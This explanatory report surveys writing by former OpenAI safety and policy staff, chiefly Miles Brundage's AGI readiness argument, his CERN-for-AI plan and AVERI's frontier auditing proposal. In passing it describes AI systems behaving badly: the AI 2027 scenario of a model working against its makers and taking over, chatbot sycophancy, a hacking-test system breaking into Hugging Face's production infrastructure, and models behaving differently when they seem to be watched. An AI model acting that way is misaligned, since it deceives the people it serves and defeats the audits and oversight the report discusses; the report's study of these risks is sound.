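# Strategy and readiness writing by former frontier AI lab researchers, beyond Situational Awareness and AI 2027

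## Who the authors are and what they were writing against

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There are few of them, mainly because training these models is so expensive. In a 2025 video, 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that also covers AI, said the hardware needed was about a tenth of the world's supply of the most advanced chips. Since 2024, many people who worked on safety and policy at these companies, above all at OpenAI, have left and begun to publish their own views on how dangerous the technology is and what companies and governments should do about it. Two of these works, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027*, became famous. Miles Brundage, Paul Christiano, Steven Adler and Richard Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, have written a good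 deal too, but their work is less well known.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, but definitions vary. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, takes Aschenbrenner to mean AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level. The definition in the 80,000 Hours video is stricter and requires every cognitive ability humans have. Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, calls AGI "an overloaded phrase" because it suggests a single threshold, and he sees a series of levels.

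Superintelligence is a later stage, when AI is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People call it slow or fast depending on how long and how abrupt they expect it to be. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each generation speeds up work on the next.

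Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. Developers train a large network on examples and rewards, then study what it does. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, engineers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and they then adjust the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. The method's weakness is that it rewards whatever looks good to the raters, who can be wrong or simply enjoy flattery. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

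### What these staff do, and why so many left

Alignment researchers at a lab devise and test training methods. Safety staff examine models before release, often by inviting outsiders to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming), and describe the risks in a system card, a public document released with the model. Governance staff work on company rules, legislation and forecasts. In his last job at OpenAI, called readiness, Brundage advised executives and the board on whether the company and the outside world could handle increasingly capable AI. These jobs overlap, and Brundage credits the policy research and readiness teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and driving its first several system cards.

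OpenAI's troubles with its safety staff became public in late 2023, when the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors, according to Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025). In May 2024 the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Within days, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance staff in April, estimated that nearly half of the employees once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. This is one former employee's estimate, but Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left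 OpenAI* makes the scale plausible. It lists more than a dozen people who left in 2024, though several of them did not mainly work on safety.

Brundage's account of his resignation goes furthest towards explaining why these departures led to essays. He found it hard to publish on the subjects he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people there reviewed what it put out. He had helped write the company's publication policies and thought some limits reasonable, but for him they had "become too much". In its report on his departure, Fortune (2024) recalled an earlier sign of this difficulty, when Altman rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Brundage also wanted people to believe him, and he had observed that they often dismiss warnings about rapid AI progress as hype when the warnings come from someone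 in the industry.

Not every departure was a protest. Brundage called his role at OpenAI "essentially my dream job" and told most readers who asked that they should consider working there. Ngo's resignation message was critical, but he also wrote that he had enjoyed his time there.

### Four former OpenAI researchers

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, starting as a research scientist on the policy team and later becoming head of policy research and then senior advisor for AGI readiness. Before that, he earned a doctorate at Arizona State University and worked at Oxford and, briefly, at the US Department of Energy. He left OpenAI in October 2024 to work on AI policy from outside the industry, and the company reassigned the members of his readiness team to other groups. At least one colleague then resigned, citing his departure and the team's closure.

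Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on RLHF, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI. In 2024 he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, where he worked on evaluating frontier models. He returned to run ARC in August 2026, as he announced in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026).

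A month later, on 9 September 2026, he also returned to OpenAI, joining the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He remains a government adviser but recuses himself in that role from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Anything he has published since joining the board comes from a member of OpenAI's governing body and needs to be read differently from what he wrote as an outsider. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asks the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and it is sensible to judge him by the same standard.

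Steven Adler describes himself on his forum profile as a former safety researcher and technical program manager at OpenAI, from 2020 to 2024. He led safety work on product launches and on speculative long-term systems. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure on 27 January 2025 in a post on X, where he called the contest to build AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside".

Richard Ngo was a research engineer at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in 2021, where he worked on governance and forecasting and eventually reported to Brundage. He resigned in November 2024, about three weeks after Brundage, with "a lot of unanswered questions" about the previous twelve months. He also co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a paper on why advanced models might end up with unintended goals.

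These four have backgrounds in safety and policy and take the prospect of AGI seriously. Some other former frontier lab researchers, better known for technical work, doubt that language models will lead to AGI.

### The two documents everyone knows

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He had worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he released the 165-page series of essays that June. He extrapolated from trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold annual gain. To these he added "unhobbling", his term for the gains from turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a good high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.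 Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He concluded that the labs must guard their secrets against China, that the "free world" must keep its lead, and that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces their successors. In March 2027 one of them can match the best human programmer, and by December the company has superintelligence. Along the way, the safety team catches a model working against its makers, and a committee must decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending the committee keeps using the model and AI systems take over,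 and in the other it slows down and things go better. Kokotajlo and his colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They insisted that they were predicting, not recommending, and in November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, with their median estimates somewhat later.

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both put dates and a contest with China near the centre, and some less famous writers respond to them on those points. In his leaving post, four months after *Situational Awareness*, Brundage gave racing a rival country "as quickly as possible" as an example of an especially bad proposal. Much of the other writing wasn't a reply to anyone, and Christiano was writing about catastrophe and takeoff years earlier. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, interviewed Ngo about a long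 report on the dangers of AGI.

The two sides also know each other. Aschenbrenner thanked Leike and Sutskever, among others, and dedicated his essays to Sutskever. Ngo, who knew Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, says he was "squarely in the safety camp" while there. Ngo thinks Aschenbrenner persuaded himself that calling for a race was good for safety, partly because the call would bring safety ideas to more powerful people. He considers that reasoning bad and self-deceptive. Ngo bases this view partly on the text and partly on knowing Aschenbrenner, and admits that he cannot remember Aschenbrenner's own answer well enough to report it.

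### What a former employee can say

The most common limit on former staff is confidentiality, which stops them from disclosing what they learned at work. A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it bars criticism even when it is based entirely on public facts.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024). The agreement forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Altman replied that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in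 OpenAI exit agreements*.

A clause can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced, because they have to decide whether to sign before they know whether it will be. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to give up millions. Six days after the Vox report, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. On that wording, Kokotajlo kept his equity. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, with an exception for mutual agreements, and promised to remove those terms from its exit paperwork. Brundage, Ngo and Adler left after this change, and Christiano had left three years before it.

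Confidentiality obligations remained after the change, and they limit what these authors can disclose. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise a public letter by current and former lab employees. Platformer, in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer inferred from the letter that agreements with the company forbade the signatories from saying more. Aschenbrenner said his essays rested on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. These authors therefore argue mostly from public evidence. Brundage thought in 2024 that public evidence was enough, because he saw no large gap between what the labs had and what the public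 could use.

Money can influence a writer even without a contract. A former employee who keeps shares gains when the company's value rises, and may also be reluctant to offend the people who decide when staff can sell. Aschenbrenner had a different financial interest, having launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes. Investors in the fund do well if others come to share his forecast. This is a reason to check the trend lines independently, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

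Friendship and professional standing are harder to measure. Brundage said it is hard to be impartial about people you work with every day. In September 2026, Ngo publicly objected to Christiano's return to OpenAI. He wrote that fear of antagonizing executives had governed many of his own actions there, and that he had often made excuses for conduct that contradicted the company's stated mission. He recalled senior safety researchers pushing to bring Altman back in 2023 because they feared losing influence. He also said he had found no criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years Christiano worked there.

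Ngo's confession about himself is strong evidence, since he had little to gain from it. The point about Christiano is weaker, because an employee who broadly agreed with the company, or who complained in private, would have left the same public record. Ngo nonetheless called him a brilliant researcher in the same post, and then gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations where Christiano's ideas are very influential. In a field this small, publicly disagreeing about strategy usually also means disagreeing with a former manager or a friend.

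### Where the writing appears

Brundage, Christiano and Adler publish personal newsletters on Substack, which emails a writer's posts to subscribers. They can write at any length and don't need an editor's approval. Short announcements, including Leike's and Adler's resignations, tend to go on X.

Longer technical and strategic arguments often appear on LessWrong, a forum where people interested in reasoning and AI risk vote on posts and answer them at length, or on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for specialists. Christiano announced his return to ARC on the Alignment Forum. Readers can post criticism within hours, and it stays attached to the text, though neither site works like a scientific journal. Adler once corrected a reviewer there over an analogy in a book on superintelligence, then added a note to his comment conceding that the reviewer had been right. Forum posts assume a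 lot of background knowledge, however, and a newcomer may meet several unexplained abbreviations before reaching the argument.

Newspaper opinion pages reach people who would never visit such a forum, but they limit a writer to a few hundred words and a single point, while podcasts allow hours of conversation. Ngo talked to Filan while still working at OpenAI and to the podcast Manifold after he had left. He has also written fiction, and *The Gentle Romance*, his collection of 22 stories about AI and humanity, came out in December 2025.

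## Miles Brundage on whether anyone is ready for AGI

Brundage explained his resignation in an October 2024 newsletter post, answering questions he expected people to ask. One was how OpenAI and the world were doing on AGI readiness. He answered that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either.

### What he meant by ready

Brundage uses "ready for AGI" to mean prepared to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" safely, securely and beneficially. Roughly, safety is about how a system behaves, security is about who can steal it or tamper with it, and benefit is about who gains from it. He sees AI as rising through levels, so his definition sets no final point at which anyone is ready, and a company could be ready for its next model but not for the one after. He applies the term to both OpenAI and the wider world, and the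 world's readiness includes regulating OpenAI.

Brundage separated being ready now from being on track to be ready "at the relevant time". He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute that the company was unready in 2024. He gave no verdict or probability on the harder question of whether it would be ready in time, saying only that the gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career. This makes the post less of an accusation than it first appears. People rarely finish the safeguards for a technology years before it exists, so "not ready" was a fairly safe thing to say.

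Brundage wrote that readiness for AGI depends partly on the culture of safety and security inside the labs, where he counted recent additions to OpenAI's board as progress. Culture matters so much because the law settles few of the important decisions, which leaves them to the people at the company. Readiness also depends on how regulation changes companies' incentives. The other factors, how AI capabilities develop and how hard safety turns out to be, are largely outside anyone's control.

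Brundage argues that regulation matters because AI companies don't trust one another. Each assumes that its rivals will cut corners and can't check whether they do, so it has a reason to cut corners itself. He concedes that commercial incentives sometimes favour safety, but thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are unfamiliar, or unlikely but enormous.

Much of the post concerns public understanding, though Brundage doesn't include it in his list of factors. He had once told effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting AI wasn't the best use of their time, since many sensible policies don't depend on the exact date. By 2024 he had changed his mind, because he thought most policymakers won't act until a problem looks urgent. He cited the neglected warnings about pandemics before COVID as an example.

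### Leaving, and the end of the team

Besides wanting fewer limits on publishing and wanting to be believed, Brundage left OpenAI because he expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside. He had already told the company's executives and board what he thought it needed to do for its own readiness. OpenAI offered his new venture money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, with no review of what he published. He appreciated the offer but hadn't accepted it, because it might compromise his independence or appear to.

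When OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team, its economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage worked on handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a group called Mission Alignment. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called Brundage one of the last of an old guard and took his departure as a sign that the OpenAI they had known was gone. The team's work may have continued elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI no longer had a separate team responsible for readiness as a whole.

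### The research agenda

Brundage listed six topics and expected to settle on one or two of them eventually:

- Assessing and forecasting AI progress. He thought commercial and academic incentives both skewed the existing work, which left room for nonprofits. He also wanted to know why people inside the labs find rapid progress so much easier to take seriously than people outside do.
- Regulating the safety and security of frontier AI. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years. That is too soon to build new institutions from nothing, so he looked to existing legal powers and to the way the EU would apply its AI Act. He also wanted to work out how a company can prove its model is safe without giving away its secrets, a problem familiar from arms control.
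- Economic effects. With the right policies for sharing the gains, he thought AI could make a comfortable early retirement easily achievable within years. Before that he expected it to automate work that people can do remotely, and he worried about those who badly want a job. He wanted analysis of whether a tax on robots or computing power would do better than taxes not aimed at AI.
- Speeding up beneficial uses. Even someone who cares only about risk should want these, he argued, because they can make society more resilient and show competitors that they have interests in common. He was also concerned about a widening gap between free and paid AI.
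- Compute governance, which means governing AI through the chips it runs on. Authorities can detect chips, count them and withhold them, and very few companies can make them. The US office that oversees exported chips was, he complained, severely short of staff and money.
- "AI grand strategy", his name for the big choices, such as whether to concentrate development or spread it out, and how fast to go. He wondered whether AI could have an equivalent of the social cost of carbon, the figure economists use to price the harm done by emissions.

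### A CERN for AI

In the same post, Brundage complained that proposals for international cooperation, such as a "CERN for AI", were too vague to judge. CERN is the European physics laboratory whose member countries jointly build and run very expensive instruments. About two months later, Brundage tried to supply the missing detail in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which he co-wrote while at OpenAI, had included a similar idea, an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. His new plan was much more ambitious because the joint project would build the most capable models itself.

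A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would go through four steps, with some overlap:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres. Existing data centres, in his description, are either big and insecure or small and secure. Government hackers, perhaps from the US National Security Agency, would attack the new ones regularly to find weaknesses.
2. Pool safety research. Companies would test one another's models, agree on a common policy for scaling up, and invite the public to debate how much risk is acceptable.
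3. Combine computing power, engineers and algorithmic secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. Spread the benefits, through remote access, weaker copies of the models and solutions to shared problems.

He also calls it the "5-4-5 Plan", after the top levels of three scales. The project would first reach level 5 security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then level 4 safety, and only then level 5 capability. He reasons that if the partners pooled their capabilities first, thieves would probably steal them.

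Brundage's case is partly moral. He argues that everyone is exposed to the danger, so everyone should share the benefits, and neither one company nor one government should be in charge. His practical case starts with scarce talent, since the best security engineer can help only one of today's competing projects, which may not be the most advanced. He also wants a single project to be far ahead, because a clear leader can stop to work on safety more easily than a company with rivals close behind.

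Nobody wants to commit first, so he suggested small reciprocal steps, in which one company contributes 1% of its computing power, another matches it, and the first raises its share to 3%. Contracts could also take effect only once enough parties had signed. He wanted the United States to lead, with early help from its close intelligence allies and from countries that matter to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thought the question of including China would have to be addressed soon.

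Brundage accepts that a badly designed version could concentrate power and make matters much worse. He would therefore separate control over the machines from their location. Governments and the public would influence the rules for the AI's behaviour, high-stakes decisions would need wide approval, and people chosen at random might make some of those decisions. He cites CERN itself and electricity utilities as precedents, but they are weak ones, because whoever physically ran this project might hold technology that makes formal voting rules irrelevant, while a utility can't use its power stations to overpower its regulator.

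Brundage's own later work raises an even more serious difficulty for the plan. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote that superhuman AI would be cheaper and easier to build than most people think and "won't be monopolized". In April he and Grace Werner wrote of the "impossibility of an AGI monopoly". Later that year, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #132 Part 2*, Brundage predicted that big gaps in core capability would matter less than safety restrictions and the computing power a company allows for each answer. If he is right, a merged project would have a shorter lead and less time to be careful. Working together on security and safety would still make sense, but the case for merging the development of capabilities, which is the dangerous step, would be much weaker.

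Other critics dislike the label. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, argues for an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The discussion of the post cites a Simon Institute catalogue of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that call themselves a CERN for AI. Some would test models and others would build them. Brundage also had doubts about the name. In June 2025 he used the crisis over Iran to argue that an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA could not by itself prevent international crises over AI.

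A later proposal, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), drops American leadership and would have Europe and other "bridge powers" pool their computing power. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. A project that struggles to keep up might give its members more independence, but it couldn't provide the breathing room Brundage wanted.

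### How fast to go

In October 2024 Brundage asked for a debate about the ideal pace of AI that went beyond a quarrel between "e/acc", a movement for going as fast as possible, and campaigners for a pause. His CERN plan contains part of an answer, which concerns the order of work more than a fixed speed. Brundage would put security and safety first, without freezing AI during those early steps, and he expects, and probably wants, progress to accelerate afterwards. If the safety work hadn't met the agreed limit on risk, the project would slow down for as long as its lead over outsiders allowed.

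By 2026, more than 1,300 lab employees had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter. Critics of their letter, in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, replied that it rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building a way to slow down is a good response. The third claim is the hardest for Brundage. Slowing down has drawbacks even when it works, and a developer that slows alone may lose the lead to someone less careful. His plan deals with this only if the coalition is already ahead or its rivals agree to slow down too. The idea still has powerful supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose second essay on pacing, described by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, has a five-part outline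 for legislation.

### "Time's Up"

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did unusually well at coding and mathematics. The same day, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to arrive within the next few years.

His argument is mostly about training. A language model learns a lot by predicting internet text, and with enough trial and error after that, he says, AI can beat people at any well-defined task. Companies had only begun to scale up this second stage. He expected them also to build bigger data centres, teach models to operate computers and use AI to do more of the research. None of this needed a major new idea. He didn't expect ideas, chips or energy to run out either, barring a war or catastrophe. He admitted that the argument wasn't airtight, and its weak point is probably that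 it covers only well-defined tasks. Nobody can quickly score an attempt in much of law, management or science, so success at coding doesn't guarantee success there.

Brundage's goals for the end of 2025 included comprehensive AI regulation in the United States, many more government AI experts with security clearances, much better safety culture at companies, and progress in international talks on military AI. He put security first, because a government can't control a technology that anyone can steal. He thought there was no time for "10,000 more papers" about these immediate steps.

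Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, rejects the confidence behind this. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, from September 2025, he writes that nobody knows when such systems will exist, or whether they will. His own guess was between 2029 and 2035, with a lot of uncertainty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, rejecting a fast takeoff and comparing planning for what lies beyond their own scenario to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. This objection applies most to detailed rules for systems that nobody has seen, and much less to secure data centres or better-informed officials, which would be worth having even if Brundage's forecast were ten years too early.

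Events since then have supported him on timing. In August 2026 Achiam, by then OpenAI's chief futurist, argued that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). That autumn, Anthropic added a warning to its stock-market filing that AI might "imminently" be accelerating progress dramatically, by the company's own definition (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). It is still debatable whether AI surpasses humans in nearly every domain, but "the next few years" aren't over.

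The government missed Brundage's policy deadline. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created only a voluntary scheme for government testing, and the prospects in Congress looked poor, as the title of Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* suggests. Brundage had also wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the commerce secretary dismissed earlier safety rules as censorship. Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the same body early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The government had gained some ability to examine models, but this fell far short of the comprehensive regulation he had called for.

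### Whether anyone can measure readiness

The October 2024 definition of readiness doesn't specify a level of capability or an acceptable level of risk, so nobody can measure readiness with it alone. Anyone testing a lab would first have to say which systems the lab is supposed to be ready for.

Security is the easiest part to define precisely. In the CERN plan, Brundage counts the security step as a success when weights can't leave the data centre without "a highly visible series of decisions" involving many people. Skilled attackers can test this by trying to extract the weights. If they fail, that is good evidence that the weights are secure, although a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

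Safety is much harder. Brundage asks whether the public would accept, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for the next level of AI capability. Insurers can estimate rare risks when they have long records of similar cases, but no such record exists for a new and more capable AI. A lab can show test results, a monitoring system and an argument for why the model won't behave differently outside the tests. Outsiders can find flaws in that argument, but they can't use it to reliably establish that the risk is as low as one in a million. Brundage recognises the problem but doesn't say what would count as a rigorous enough estimate.

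Brundage wanted a culture in which staff could quickly disprove a false claim by their leaders and those leaders could be replaced. Such a culture is also difficult because an outsider can check that a whistleblowing process exists, but no one can tell whether it works until someone has something damaging to report.

Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025) offered a more manageable way to track society's progress. He asks whether there are standards for safety and security, whether leading developers have incentives to follow them, and whether there is evidence that they do. An observer can answer all three questions at least roughly. But a company could comply with every standard and still be unready if the standards were too weak for the systems it was building.

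Some of the necessary evidence now exists in early form. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangements include a secure workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Good results from such assessments, and from a serious attempt by outsiders to steal the weights, would support a claim that OpenAI was ready for a particular model. They would be weak evidence that it was ready for the next model, and almost no evidence that the world was ready.

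### What he has revised

Brundage quickly narrowed his agenda. By February 2025 he had listed five "very important things" he wouldn't work on that year, hoping others would. In May he argued that policy should pay more attention to AI companies' overall practices and less to the properties of individual systems. This fits his original idea of readiness, since a lab's culture and security aren't properties of any one model.

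The change since the CERN plan is larger. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). That goal assumes there are many developers who need checking, whereas the CERN plan would have gathered the most advanced work into one project. In April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage's *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* discussed weaknesses in the AI laws of California and New York and the case for judging whole organisations. He doesn't seem to think the gaps of 2024 have closed.

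AVERI's work on verification does continue one of Brundage's earlier interests. In the CERN post, he had said he might start an organisation to work on that proposal and on the related problem of how sceptical outsiders can verify that an AI system is safe without making it easier to steal.

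## Miles Brundage's proposal for outside audits of AI companies

In 2024, Brundage wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI. Outsiders had no good way to check whether that was changing, and in 2025 he co-founded AVERI, an auditing institute, to work on this problem. He is its executive director and describes it as a think tank. *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page for applicants to the MATS research training programme, lists sample AVERI projects, including standards for auditors' access and conflicts of interest, and plans for a body to oversee the auditors.

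AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. According to The Decoder, some of it came from AI company employees who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". The target was $13 million, enough to pay 14 staff for two years, according to a summary of Fortune's launch report. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, stands to gain if audits spread, because it has proposed an insurance standard that takes them into account. AVERI accepts free access to models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

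The full proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out with the launch. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Its 48 authors include Steven Adler and Dean Ball, who disputes Brundage's timelines. Not all of the authors endorse every claim.

### What auditors would examine

Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against the law, industry best practice and the company's own policies. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, behaviour the developers didn't intend, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The proposal excludes broad effects like economic upheaval, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

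Under the proposal, auditors would also assess the whole company, because an auditor who judges one model correctly can still misjudge the overall danger. A company runs many versions at once, and some internal tools have wider permissions than the public product. Engineers may change a filter the week after the audit. A company may also protect its public service well but keep the model weights on a poorly protected server.

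An incident in summer 2026 supports this view. Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that, during a test of hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. An audit limited to products already on sale would have had little chance of catching the problem.

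Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. They would ask how secure the hardware is and what the company uses it for, since unexplained computing power could mean an undisclosed training run or just bad bookkeeping. On governance, they would ask who decides on a release, what happens after an incident and whether staff cut corners.

### Access, money and independence

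At a minimum, auditors need to be able to query a model freely. For firmer conclusions, they also need versions without safety filters, the weights, training records, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. Companies will worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site or on monitored devices, and that no single auditor see all of the most sensitive material. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

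Who should pay for the audits is still undecided. Philanthropists and the AI companies fund most assessments today. The paper rules out fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Insurers could pay, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Regulators could also run a fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a version in which frontier companies pay into a common fund. Brundage and his co-authors don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress on an alternative by the end of 2026.

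The proposal's other protections come largely from financial auditing. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, people moving between labs and audit firms would observe a cooling-off period, and audit firms would disclose their financial ties. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

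One of these borrowed rules fits AI auditing badly. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. An AI auditor with six equal clients and no other business would get about 17% of its fees from each. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, which would weaken the protection.

### Four levels of assurance

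Since audits differ in depth, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so a top-level audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's security is terrible. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they can still miss | Feasible |
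|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to a model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, wider interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
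| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

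Brundage and his coauthors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They designed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China in which each side expects the other to cheat.

Suppose a company claims that nobody can copy its model weights out of the data centre without approval from several senior people. At AAL-1, the auditor reads an overview of the safeguards, interviews a few of the people responsible and accepts a written statement from the company. Querying the model hardly helps, because its answers don't reveal who can access the weights. After three weeks, the auditor could report finding no obvious gap between the company's policy and the documents it supplied, but couldn't tell whether engineers follow the policy or whether someone has already taken the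 weights.

At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would check logs that the company can't secretly alter. They would visit data centres at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and attack the verification system itself. Employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft. The teams could then conclude that the weights hadn't left by any route they monitor, and that they would quickly detect a breach even if the company tried to hide it. They could still be wrong if the encryption had an unknown flaw.

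The paper estimates that nobody will be able to give that second verdict before late 2027. The first verdict is of little use on a question like theft, where the danger depends on what people actually do. A worried customer would probably learn more from an ordinary penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in.

### Methods that lag behind the models

Auditing methods are developing more slowly than AI systems. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. A month earlier, the research lab Transluce had found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user was presented as an AI lab employee, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes showed in their written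 reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Auditors therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same way under test as it does with the public.

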